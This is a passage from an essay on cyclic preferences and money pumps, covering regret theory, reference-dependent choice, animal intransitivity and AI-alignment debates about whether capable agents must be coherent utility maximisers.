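That last remark describes the traveller. Gustafsson's reply about sunk costs doesn't apply to her, because the ride is still ahead of her each time she buys a ticket. Suppose she is at C, the fare home is 1, and the ride is worth 2 to her. She gains 1 by going, whether or not she could have stayed at home all day for free. She can therefore follow separability at every stop and still go all the way round.

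Gustafsson's answer to Machina even supports the traveller's case. If Abigail getting the treat fairly can be a different outcome from her getting it unfairly, then a rational agent can care how a state came about, as the traveller does.

The professor's concern for lost options gives him a reason not to pay, whereas the traveller's love of moving is meant to give her a reason to pay. The fact that she could have stayed at home for free can't explain why a round trip is worth its fare. So even if Gustafsson is wrong and the professor may care about the free A, this does not help to show that going round in a circle is worthwhile.

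Some pleasures do depend on thoughts about lost options. A man may enjoy a taxi ride more because he thinks of the walk he could have taken in the rain. But the pleasure comes from his belief that he could have walked, and he would enjoy the ride just as much if a flood had closed the footpath without his knowing. He is paying for something he feels in the taxi, so he is in the same position as the traveller.

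The traveller can still make the mistake that Gustafsson describes. Suppose the fare from C rises to 2.5 while she is there. She likes C as much as home, and the ride is worth only 2 to her, so she is better off staying. If she goes on because she has already paid for two rides, she is committing the sunk cost fallacy. If she goes on only because she planned a round trip, she is caring about a plan for its own sake. But if she would also enjoy completing the circle, and that pleasure is worth more than 0.5 to her, she should buy the ticket, because she can still have that pleasure.

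## What if an option's value depends on the alternative or the starting point?

Gustafsson's professor expects to feel nothing about the job he could have kept for free, but most people aren't like that. A woman who turns down a bet and then sees it win will probably wish she had taken it, and she may take that feeling into account when deciding whether to bet. David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) suggests that expected utility theory may seem to fail because it describes outcomes only in money. If someone would pay a little to avoid regret, the description of her outcomes should include it.

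Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. In both theories, an option's value depends on what the agent rejects to get it, which can produce cyclic preferences.

### How regret leads in a circle

Suppose the option a woman chose pays x, and the one she rejected would have paid y. Let u(x) be what x is worth to her on its own. Getting x is then worth

u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)),

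where R is positive if she rejoices, negative if she feels regret, and zero if the two payments are equally good. Had she chosen the other way, she would have had u(y) + R(u(y) − u(x)). If d is the difference u(x) − u(y), the advantage of her choice is

Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

To compare two options A and B, she works out this advantage for each event that might occur, multiplies it by the event's probability, and adds up the results. If event j has probability pⱼ, and A and B would then pay aⱼ and bⱼ, she finds A at least as good as B exactly when

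Σ pⱼ Q(u(aⱼ) − u(bⱼ)) ≥ 0.

If Q(d) = d, regret has no effect and the formula reduces to expected utility. Regret theory usually assumes that large differences count more than proportionally, so that one difference of 20 outweighs two differences of 10. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, call this regret aversion.

Consider three options whose payments depend on which of three equally likely events occurs:

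| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose u is the amount of money and each lead counts as its square. Between A and B, B leads by 10 in events 1 and 2, which counts as 100 + 100 = 200. A leads by 20 in event 3, which counts as 400, so she prefers A. Likewise, she prefers B to C and C to A, each time by 400 to 200. Yet all three options are the same lottery, with equal chances of 10, 20 and 30.

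The cycle depends on which of the options' payments occur together. If a separate draw decided each option's payment, she would be as likely to receive any given amount more than the alternative paid as to receive that much less, so she would be indifferent between all three.

Suppose we count her regret as part of the outcome. Missing out on an amount d lowers the outcome's worth by d²/10, and she never rejoices. If she takes A over B, she misses out on 10 in two of the three events. Regret subtracts 10 each time, or 6.7 on average, so A's worth falls from 20 to 13.3. If she takes B over A, she misses out on 20 in one event. That subtracts 40, or 13.3 on average, so B is worth only 6.7. The other two pairs work the same way. "A rather than B", "B rather than C" and "C rather than A" are worth 13.3 each and the three opposite choices are worth 6.7 each, so there is no cycle.

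Unlike Herb with his car shares, this woman can explain why the alternative matters to her. If she takes B over A, there is a one-in-three chance that she will find out she missed 20. We can remove that chance of finding out by paying her winnings into an account without telling her the amount or the event. If she no longer cares which option she has, regret explains her choices. If she still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she can't use regret to justify those preferences.

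### Can a trader pump someone who fears regret?

Loomes and Sugden answered the money pump argument by pointing out that the pump introduces a third option, which changes the regret attached to the first two. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, builds this into the theory. When the agent has more than two acts to choose from, the preference between any two depends on the whole set of acts available.

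Suppose that all three options in the example are open and that the woman compares what she gets with the best payment available. If she takes A, she gets 10, 20 or 30, and the best available payment is 30 each time. Regret subtracts 40, 10 and 0 from these payments, so A is worth the average payment of 20 minus the average regret of 50/3, or about 3.3. B and C are worth the same, because they pay the same amounts in a different order. A trader who leads her from A to C and from C to B can't then charge her for going back to A, since she is indifferent among the three options.

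One could object that C is gone by the time of the last offer, when she holds B and the trader offers her A for a small fee. If she thinks only about A and B, she prefers A and pays. Loomes and Sugden's answer works only if she still minds about the option she gave up. This is believable, since people do brood over offers they turned down, and because the regret is still to come, counting it doesn't violate separability. But her protection then depends on her temperament, and a woman who forgets an offer as soon as she declines it can still lose her money.

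The answer also means that an extra option can make her worse off even if she never takes it. A is worth 13.3 to her when B is the only alternative, but 3.3 when C is available too. Her choices also violate the contraction property. She may take A when all three are open, but if B is withdrawn, she has to switch to C. Someone who thinks rational choices must satisfy this property will conclude that Loomes and Sugden have replaced one fault with another. A defender can reply that C adds a new way to be disappointed, so A is no longer quite the same prospect. That seems right if the disappointment is real, but the defender has then given up the claim that her preferences between A, B and C are cyclic, because on this view she consistently ranks prospects that include regret.

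### Do people choose in circles?

Loomes and colleagues started from a puzzle about pairs of bets. Many people choose a likely, modest prize over an unlikely, large one, yet put a higher price on the bet with the large prize. Cyclic preferences could explain this, but so could the methods experimenters use to get people to name prices, so Loomes and colleagues didn't ask for prices.

They gave 200 people twenty choices each, fifteen of which came from five sets of three options. A twenty-sided die determined which choice would count, and a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, sealed in an envelope until the end, determined the payment. In one set, the long shot paid £18 on tickets 1 to 30, the middle bet paid £8 on tickets 1 to 60, and the third option paid £4 whatever the ticket.

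Regret theory allows people to prefer the middle bet to the long shot, the £4 to the middle bet, and the long shot to the £4. Suppose that £4, £8 and £18 are worth 7, 11 and 20 to someone, and that leads again count as their squares:

| Choice | Score of the preferred option | Score of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Middle bet over long shot | 0.3 × 11² = 36.3 | 0.3 × 9² = 24.3 |
| £4 over middle bet | 0.4 × 7² = 19.6 | 0.6 × 4² = 9.6 |
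| Long shot over £4 | 0.3 × 13² = 50.7 | 0.7 × 7² = 34.3 |

Without regret, the £4 would be worth 7, the middle bet 6.6 and the long shot 6. Regret reverses only the comparison between the long shot and the £4, because falling 13 short of the jackpot causes disproportionately large regret.

The theory rules out the opposite cycle, in which someone prefers the long shot to the middle bet, the middle bet to the £4, and the £4 to the long shot. Adding up the three comparisons shows why. On tickets 1 to 30, the long shot pays more than the middle bet, which pays more than the £4. The £4 therefore falls short of the long shot by the sum of those two gaps, and the theory gives that one large gap more weight than the two smaller ones together. On tickets 31 to 60, the middle bet pays more than the £4, which pays more than the long shot, so the large gap is now the long shot's shortfall against the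 middle bet, and it again outweighs the other two. On the remaining tickets the differences cancel out. The total is negative, so the three preferences can't all hold.

Depending on the set, between 14% and 29% of people made cyclic choices. Across the experiment, 98 people cycled only in the direction that regret theory allows, 19 only in the other direction, 11 in both, and 72 not at all. Loomes and colleagues also considered people who treat all twenty questions as a single lottery. Anyone who cycles picks each of the three options once, so both directions give her the same lottery and she has no reason to favour either direction.

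They thought that random mistakes would also produce both kinds of cycle equally often, but mistakes can produce one kind more often than the other. Suppose that everyone really ranks the £4 first, the middle bet second and the long shot last, as 42 of the 100 people who saw this set did. One mistake, choosing the long shot over the £4, produces the predicted cycle, whereas the opposite cycle takes two. If people get the choice between the long shot and the £4 wrong one time in five, and each of the other choices wrong one time in ten, about 16% will show the predicted cycle (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2) and fewer than 1% the opposite one. In the experiment, 16 people showed the first and 2 the second. This simple example doesn't fit all the answers, since it implies that about 65 people would give the true ranking, not 42, but a mixture of rankings might fit better.

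Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) reported that researchers still hadn't agreed on whether any situation produces substantial violations of transitivity. *Risky decision making* (2016) calls the evidence from 1991 indecisive because theories with transitive preferences could also explain it.

The layout of the questions may also have influenced people. In the choice between the middle bet and the long shot, the £8 prize appeared in two columns, one for tickets 1 to 30 and one for tickets 31 to 60, because the long shot pays different amounts on those two sets of tickets. Later experiments found that people tend to give an event more weight when it appears in two parts. This favours the middle bet over the long shot, whatever people feel about regret. Against the certain £4, the £8 appeared in only one column, so the middle bet lost this advantage. Researchers now attribute part of the cycling to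 this splitting.

#### A test fitted to each person

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, raised a different worry. Everyone in the earlier experiments saw the same bets, but a given set may produce a cycle only in people with particular attitudes to money and regret. The researchers therefore measured these attitudes in 54 students in Rotterdam and designed bets to suit each student.

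Baillon and colleagues began by finding amounts of money that were equally spaced in value. A student compared a one-in-three chance of €20, with €16 otherwise, to a one-in-three chance of some larger amount, with €11 otherwise. The larger amount that made her indifferent was the next step above €20. Repeating the question from each new step gave six amounts, which on average were €20, €33, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60 and €90.40. They then asked more questions to measure how much a large lead counted compared with a small one. In the pooled answers, a lead's weight was roughly its size in steps raised to the power 1.67, so a two-step lead counted as about 3.2 and two one-step leads together as 2.

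If we number the amounts from 0 to 5, one of the fourteen sets of bets looked like this:

| Bet | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A leads B by two steps once and trails it by one step twice. The same is true of B against C and of C against A, so this is the earlier example with each student's own amounts. Anyone who gives large leads extra weight should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

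After excluding four students who seemed confused, Baillon and colleagues found that only 6% to 20% of the rest cycled on each set, and the predicted direction was no more common than the other. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would cycle 25% of the time. In simulations of people who act on regret but make mistakes, the rate was always above 25%, and about 50% under the more realistic assumptions. The students did make mistakes often. When they saw one of these choices again, they gave the same answer only 73% of the time, as we would expect if they chose wrongly about 16% of the time.

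The theory had some success with the students whose measured attitudes were furthest from expected utility. The more weight these students gave to large leads, the more often they cycled in the predicted direction, but none cycled on more than three sets. Prospect theory predicted the choices better. There, the weight of a payment depends on how it ranks among the same bet's other payments, not on what the rejected bet would have paid. Each bet then has a value of its own, so preferences can't form a cycle.

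This is strong evidence against the simple version of regret theory, though not against every kind of cycle. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna tested lotteries that beat one another in a circle, like the three dice discussed earlier. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, they concluded that the cycles came from real intransitive preferences, not noise. Even if they are right, people can prefer whichever lottery is more likely to win without feeling any regret, so regret may not excuse the participants' cycles.

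### When giving something up hurts more than gaining it helps

An option's value can also depend on what the agent already has. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) describes an experiment in which Jack Knetsch gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar. When he let them swap a few minutes later, they strongly tended to keep what they had. In surveys, people also often ask several times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it.

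In 1991, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a theory of preferences that depend on the starting point. The agent judges options by what she would gain and lose relative to a reference point, usually what she has now. A loss counts for more than an equal gain, and each further unit gained or lost counts for less than the one before. In the simplest version, she gives each gain and loss a value and adds them up.

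If the starting point mattered only by making losses count for more than gains, it would discourage trade and prevent cycles. Suppose a woman loses more by giving up a mug than she gains by getting one, both amounts stay the same however many mugs change hands, and the same is true of chocolate bars. In any series of swaps that returns her to where she started, she gets back as many mugs and bars as she gives up, so her total losses exceed her total gains. She would therefore refuse at least one of the swaps.

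The argument fails if further units count for less, as Munro and Sugden show with a numerical example. We can apply their numbers to mugs and bars:

| Change | Mugs | Bars |
|---|---|---|
| Gain two | 13 | 17 |
| Gain one | 12 | 9 |
| Lose one | −13 | −10 |
| Lose two | −14 | −18 |

Suppose the woman has one mug and three bars. Swapping a bar for a mug is worth 12 − 10 = 2 to her, so she does it and has two of each. Once she is used to that, swapping another bar for a mug is again worth 2, and she ends up with three mugs and one bar. Now she can swap two mugs for two bars, which is worth 17 − 14 = 3. She is back where she began, and a trader could have charged her for each swap. This happens because she valued each mug at 12 when she gained them one at a time, but valued the two together at only 14 when she gave them up at once.

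For any one starting point, however, her preferences are consistent:

| She now has | Value of 1 mug, 3 bars | Value of 2 mugs, 2 bars | Value of 3 mugs, 1 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mug, 3 bars | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| 2 mugs, 2 bars | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 mugs, 1 bar | 3 | −4 | 0 |

Each row ranks the three collections without a cycle. A cycle appears only when we take one comparison from each row and ignore which collection she had at the time. Including that starting point removes the cycle, but it doesn't settle whether her swaps are worth their price.

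If she enjoys each gain as she makes it, and the losses reduce that enjoyment only as much as the numbers imply, the three swaps give her 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. She should then be willing to buy them as a package, and her case is like that of the traveller who values her moves. If she wouldn't buy the package, the numbers reflect tastes that change with what she has. In that case she pays for all three swaps only if she doesn't foresee those changes. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler found in 1995 that people sometimes fail to foresee such changes.

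A woman who foresees the changes and judges by her present tastes swaps once and stops. When she has two of each, she knows that another swap would lead her to pay to return to one mug and three bars, which she currently sees as a loss of 4. The upfront money pump doesn't work on her either, because she would make at most one swap in it, always from the same starting point, and her preferences from that point are transitive.

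What counts as the reference point also matters. Munro and Sugden give the example of someone who buys a newspaper every morning. As he walks up to the news-stand, his reference point may be what he has, which is no newspaper, or what he is used to, which is having one. If it is what he is used to, a few swaps in an afternoon won't change it, so a trader can't lead him in a circle that day.

Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that people trade in cycles for the reason in their example, so they propose a theory that rules out such cycles. If a series of swaps the agent is willing to make leads from one collection to another, she must not strictly prefer to swap the second back for the first. They argue that people in markets would learn to avoid preferences that others could exploit, and that a reluctance to give things up makes people less willing to make each trade in a cycle.

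They also describe a family of preferences that meets this condition. Each collection has a long-run score that doesn't depend on the starting point. The agent is reluctant to trade, so she turns down some swaps that would raise the score, but she never accepts one that lowers it. Every swap she strictly prefers raises the score, so a series of such swaps can't return her to her starting point.

Sugden (2003), in *Reference-dependent subjective expected utility*, also separates attitudes to end states from attitudes to gains and losses, and rules out cycles under weak additional assumptions. So people's preferences can depend on their starting point without being cyclic.

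### Choices that depend on hunger

A person who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later doesn't violate transitivity, because her hunger changes between the choices. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) uses this example to explain why biologists may find irrationality where there is none. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, which often means eating and can change how hungry it is.

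They tested the idea on starlings, but studied the effect of adding a poor third option, not cycles. The birds chose between more food after a longer wait and less food after a shorter one. During training they also met one of two worse options, one of which gave them more food overall than the other. If a bird's choice between the two good options depends on which poor option it has met, the bird seems to break a rule of consistent choice.

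The preference for the larger amount tended to be stronger in birds that had encountered the less nourishing of the poor options. When Schuck-Paim and colleagues gave the birds extra food to make up the difference, they could no longer detect any effect. When they left out the poor options and varied only the extra food, the preference changed again. So the birds seem to have been responding to how well fed they were. A larger meal probably makes more difference to a bird with low reserves.

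Hunger may also explain the results of an experiment with grey jays, in which the birds' willingness to go further into a tube for more raisins depended on the choices they had faced before. By then, one group had collected about 62 raisins and the other about 25. Where hunger explains an inconsistency, we can remove it by including the animal's energy reserves in its state, though Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals.

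#### Options kept in reserve

An animal's choices can form a cycle even if its hunger doesn't change between them. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that an animal can choose intransitively while maximising its fitness, roughly its expected success in surviving and reproducing. The options it has now affect what it can expect later, so even an option it doesn't choose may be useful as insurance against a run of bad luck.

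An invented example shows how this can work. A bird has time for two meals before nightfall and needs 5 units of food to survive the night. Patch A gives 2 or 3 units with equal probability. Patch B gives 3 units nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Patch C gives 5 units with a probability of 55% and otherwise nothing. Only two patches are open, and both will still be open for the second meal. If the bird chooses its second meal as well as it can, its chances of survival are:

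| Open patches | Starting at A | Starting at B | Starting at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95% | 90% | – |
| B and C | – | 86.5% | 79.8% |
| C and A | 77.5% | – | 79.8% |

So the bird should go to A rather than B, to B rather than C, and to C rather than A. A is a good place to start if B is also open, because a bird that finds only 2 units at A has a 90% chance of getting the 3 it still needs at B. If C is the only other patch, that chance is 55%. If all three patches are open, the bird should start at B, which gives it a 95.5% chance of survival, because it may still survive by going to C if it finds nothing at B.

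This cycle disappears once the options are fully described. "A, with B to fall back on" and "A, with C to fall back on" are different prospects, and the bird ranks all such prospects by its chance of survival. Unlike the professor who cares about the free A, the bird is responding to something it can still use, so its choices also satisfy separability.

The time an option takes can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's press release *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a 2014 model by John McNamara, Peter Trimmer and Alasdair Houston in which foods take different times to handle. An animal that prefers an orange to a banana, and a banana to an apple, may not do best by choosing the orange over the apple. The release compares this to a small developer who renovates one house at a time and has to consider what else she could buy and when she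 will be free to buy it. Here too, naming the fruit or the house describes the option incompletely, because it omits the time the option takes.

In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) takes biologists' findings of rational intransitivity as a reason to accept several concepts of rationality, with transitivity part of some models and not others. But one concept can cover the bird example if we say which options we mean, because the bird's choices between patches are intransitive while its preferences between prospects of survival are transitive.

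Cyclic choices in other animals are harder to justify. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that a monkey called Ada made cyclic food choices when she was well fed, and that monkeys chose more consistently when they were hungry. Ada's hunger was roughly constant within each condition, so changes in hunger can't easily explain the cycles. But she faced most pairs of foods only twice, and a monkey that isn't hungry may not care much which food it gets.

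The evidence for a real cycle seems better in the worm *C. elegans*. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes doses of three odours for which worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Differences between individual rankings, as with Condorcet's voters, don't explain this cycle. The cause seems to lie in single sensory neurons, where one odour can alter the response to another. If the rival odour changes how the chosen one smells to the worm, the cycle disappears once we include the rival in the description of each option. But if the rival changes only the direction in which the worm crawls, that description fits the behaviour without identifying anything the worm gains from its choice.

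## Can behaviour alone show that an agent is incoherent?

A biologist can watch which way a worm crawls but can't ask it what it wanted. People who think about artificial agents have a similar problem, which has led them to argue directly about whether preferences have to be about states. They wanted to know whether a very capable artificial agent must act as if it were maximising a utility function. They call an agent coherent if its preferences meet the conditions of expected utility theory, which include transitivity, so an agent with cyclic preferences is incoherent.

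### From preferences to taxi rides, and back again

Yudkowsky (2016) argued in a Stanford University talk, *The AI Alignment Problem*, that sufficiently advanced agents will behave as if they had consistent utility functions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an abridged transcript as *AI Alignment*. One of his examples is again a person whose stated preferences between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley form a circle. He expects her to spend a lot of money on Uber rides between the three cities. He concludes that if you aren't going to pay to travel in "literal circles", your preferences must be ordered.

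This is a little too strong, because someone with cyclic preferences who looks ahead may take one ride and stop, as the professor stopped at contract C.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. He argues that if outcomes are trajectories, these payments are not evidence of incoherence, because the agent may value going round in a circle more than the other trajectories open to it. He adds that no coherence theorem requires outcomes to be states.

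We can predict the rides of Yudkowsky's traveller because she tells us her preferences. Inferring the preferences of Ngo's agent from its rides is much harder, since a circular journey may come from cyclic preferences, a love of travel or a job driving a bus. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the problem with an imagined airline that claims to have money-pumped a customer who flew to Paris and then flew home.

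If Ngo's agent cares only about where it ends up and how much money it has left, it should have stayed in San Francisco and kept its $150. But we can't infer from the rides that these are the only things it cares about. Even if they are, the mistake may be in its beliefs rather than its preferences. A traveller with transitive preferences could spend the same $150 if they mistakenly thought the last taxi was going to Oakland.

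### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to find a utility function that fits anything an agent does. Suppose we know the agent's whole policy, which gives its action after every possible history of the world so far. For each history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

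The agent scores 1 at every step by following its policy and would score less if it did anything else, so it maximises U whatever its policy is. Shah notes that others had given this construction before him.

Ngo's agent scores 3 for its three rides. If it had spent the first day in San Francisco, it could have scored at most 2 over the same three days.

The construction needs a small fix if an agent's actions affect how many steps there are. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch twice and then switch itself off, but to keep twitching if it is still on after that. Following the policy scores 3, one point for each action. If the robot failed to switch itself off, it would lose one point but could then gain one for every later twitch, and so end up with more than 3. We can prevent this by giving it nothing after its first departure from the policy, or by giving 1 to the whole history that occurs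 and 0 to every other history.

Shah explains why an agent's behaviour can't show that its preferences over histories violate transitivity. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are about lotteries, so in a world without chance only transitivity remains. We see the agent bring about one history rather than the others, and we can always rank that history first. To find a cycle, we would need at least three comparisons between histories, but the agent lives through only one history.

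This doesn't show that the agent wants what U rewards. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a function of this kind, but he thinks they hardly seem to have preferences in the ordinary sense. So the construction doesn't show that Yudkowsky's traveller lacks cyclic preferences. She told us that she has them, and U would fit her rides whether or not her preferences were cyclic.

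The test of selling the whole trip at once doesn't rule out this construction either. Suppose a customer pays for each of three rides but refuses to buy the three together as a package. U gives her 1 for refusing the package and 1 for each payment, so she has again done the best thing possible. When we applied the test to the two diners, we assumed that they didn't intrinsically care whether the waiter offered the swaps together or one at a time. That assumption is sensible, but we base it on what we know about people, and the diners' choices don't require it.

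Ronny Fernandez accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximises some utility function. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he argues that we should ask whether modelling an object as a maximiser is a good idea. If so, he thinks the object's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model.

"The traveller enjoys circular tours but won't pay more than $60 a ride" is a short description, and it predicts that she will stay at home if the fare rises to $70. U makes no such prediction, because it has a separate entry for every situation and we can't fill in an entry until we know what she would do there. If the fare rises and she stays at home, that is some evidence for the short description but not for U, which would have fitted whatever she did.

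The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, one commenter points out that we could invent a code in which any system's effects have a short description. Another replies that translating between two general-purpose codes adds at most a fixed length, so a code that made very strange goals look simple would have to be very complicated itself. The first commenter answers that two codes can rank goals differently by simplicity even when the translation between them is short. This limits the method, but it matters more when two descriptions are about equally long than when one is a sentence and the other is a list of everything the traveller would ever do.

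### Is San Francisco the same place after a round trip?

Ngo also considers the case where outcomes must be states, meaning snapshots of the whole universe at one instant. The circular journey then looks incoherent, but so do some aims that seem reasonable. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years. You couldn't tell from any one snapshot whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Ngo credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

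The agent also never returns to exactly the same state. When it gets back to San Francisco, it is older, it may be sunburned, and it remembers the journey. Ngo concludes that even if preferences are over states, no series of real choices can prove that they are cyclic, because each choice is between new states.

In everyday life we ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would take this as evidence that their preferences are incoherent, although accepting the second offer leads to a state in which they remember refusing the first. But no coherence theorem forbids an agent from caring a great deal about that memory. Ngo therefore thinks we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but that he still stood by the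 broad argument.

He is right that the theorems don't specify which differences to ignore. Philosophers have proposed rules for this, but the rules depend on what it is rational to care about, so we can't work out how to apply them to an agent just by watching its choices.

One reply to Ngo proposes a rule based on what agents actually care about. It treats two trajectories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Such a process might be a person pursuing a goal, a company or natural selection. If a robot twitches in a random sequence, probably no such process would distinguish that exact sequence from many others. The rule therefore treats them all as one outcome, and no utility function over these outcomes can single out the sequence the robot produced.

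This blocks Shah's construction for the robot, but it doesn't make the traveller incoherent. Tourists and the companies that sell them tickets distinguish between a day on a scenic railway and a day on the sofa, so the two days belong to different groups. We have to know what people and other optimisers care about before we can draw the groups. Ngo answered that if we rely on facts about which goals to expect, arguments about coherence don't add much. That seems right about predicting goals, but once we have the groups, they are still useful for judging an agent's choices, because the agent can't excuse every inconsistency by pointing to a difference that matters to nobody.

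### Two parked cars

Grace argues, against Shah, that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. In her view, coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there together. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple will probably drive off once they resolve their conflict.

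She applies this to a program called Assistant-Bot, which buys a gym membership for its user. The program first agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes, when the $5 membership would have allowed gym use outside the evenings.

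An observer could say that Assistant-Bot likes agreeing to things, or enjoys talking to the gym's sales program. But if it really wants its user to have money and a membership, preferably a better one, and it weighs these aims differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards. Grace argues that this gives it a reason to change, and gives its makers a similar reason to change it.

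Shah's construction shows that no behaviour is impossible for a coherent agent, but Grace's second point is that some behaviours may still be much more likely than others. Suppose a creature is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. If it becomes coherent, Grace expects it to settle on something like twelve. She thinks it much less likely to develop a passion for the exact series of trades it happened to make. But a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent.

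Grace assumes, without arguing for it, that incoherent creatures have reason to reform, though she says it isn't clear that they always do by their own standards. She doesn't know how strong the pressure to become coherent is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences.

Her main point seems correct. An observer can invent a harmless motive for Assistant-Bot or a cyclic one for the traveller, but neither invention shows whether the agent is incoherent. We still need a way to find out what an agent wants. We can ask the couples in the cars, and we might be able to inspect a program, although Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a creature would count as a preference. Often we can only watch what an agent does in many different situations.

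### What a whole policy can reveal

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows how much we could learn in this way from an agent that cares only about how things end. They assume a world without chance, in which the agent always knows what state it is in. It moves from state to state until a fixed final time T, and only the state at T has any value.

Let v(s) be the value of ending in state s. We can work backwards to find the value of being in each state earlier on:

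V(s, T) = v(s),

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

A policy is optimal if, at every step and from every state, it moves to a state with the highest value available.

Now suppose that the taxis are free, and that the traveller can go to any of the three cities or stay where she is. Her policy is always to move on, from San Francisco (F) to San Jose (J), from San Jose to Berkeley (B), and from Berkeley to San Francisco. At the last step, going from F to J is optimal only if v(J) ≥ v(F). Going from J to B requires v(B) ≥ v(J), and going from B to F requires v(F) ≥ v(B). So

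v(J) ≥ v(F) ≥ v(B) ≥ v(J),

and all three cities must have the same value. The traveller's policy is optimal only for someone who doesn't mind where she ends up.

Always staying put gives the same result. If every city is within reach and she would stay in whichever one she was in, each city must be at least as good as the other two. So the theorem applies to any policy whose choices conflict in a way that connects all the final states, not just to policies that go in circles.

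An agent's choices may conflict without implying that it is indifferent between all the outcomes. Suppose a building has three prize rooms, A, B and C, and an agent can reach any of them from either the front door or the side door. It goes to A if it comes in at the front and to B if it comes in at the side. If this policy is optimal, the agent must value A and B equally, but it may value C less. Without room C, the policy would be optimal only for an agent that didn't care which room it ended in.

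In general, a policy is consistent only with equal values for all final states if and only if a chain of such conflicts links every final state to every other. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* also covers agents that are only nearly optimal. If going to the wrong room never reduces the value the agent gets by more than a small amount ε, the values of A and B can differ by at most ε.

The theorem doesn't require trades or an exploiter, but to apply it we have to know the agent's whole policy. If we see the agent come in at the front and go to A, we learn only that it likes A at least as much as the other rooms. We also have to see what it would do at the side door. If the agent is a program, we can reset it and start it at each door in turn. A person will remember her first visit, and may choose differently the second time because she has seen room A.

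### What the theorem cannot rule out

The result assumes that nothing before the end has value. As Wentworth and Lorell point out, if we can reward earlier steps however we like, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards. We only have to make the reward for each action the agent takes large enough to outweigh everything that comes later.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover the traveller who enjoys moving. It correctly implies that she has no favourite among the three cities, but it doesn't explain why she keeps moving or show that she is wrong to do so. If she has to pay for her taxis and would rather have more money, she can't justify her rides by the state she ends in. So she must value the rides themselves, be mistaken about something, or have preferences that no values fit.

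The theorem still applies to periods when the agent cares only about what comes later, as when the woman choosing between rail tours swapped tickets before she set off.

Including the past in the description of a state creates a further difficulty. One commenter on the theorem gives the agent in the building a bonus of 3 for going straight on from whichever door it used. Going straight on leads to A from the front and to B from the side, so the agent's choices now make sense. But being in room A after entering at the front now counts as a different final state from being in room A after entering at the side. If every state includes its whole past, no two routes lead to the same state, and the agent never faces the same choice twice.

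Byrnes describes the general case in the comments. Suppose the agent always starts in the same place and there is only one route to each end state. Then whatever the agent does, we can say that it wanted the end state it reached and took the only route there, so the theorem doesn't rule out any behaviour.

The laws of physics may make our world like this. If they are reversible, the exact state of every particle in 2050 contains traces of everything that happened earlier. Someone's wish never to tell a lie would then be equivalent to an absurdly complicated wish about the positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050. Byrnes calls this an irrelevant technicality, because there are many ways to reach the same result as far as anyone can measure. If he cared only about what a history ledger showed in 2050, he could do as he liked for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If nobody could alter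 the ledger, he thinks we should say that he cares about the trajectory and that the ledger is a way of giving him that preference.

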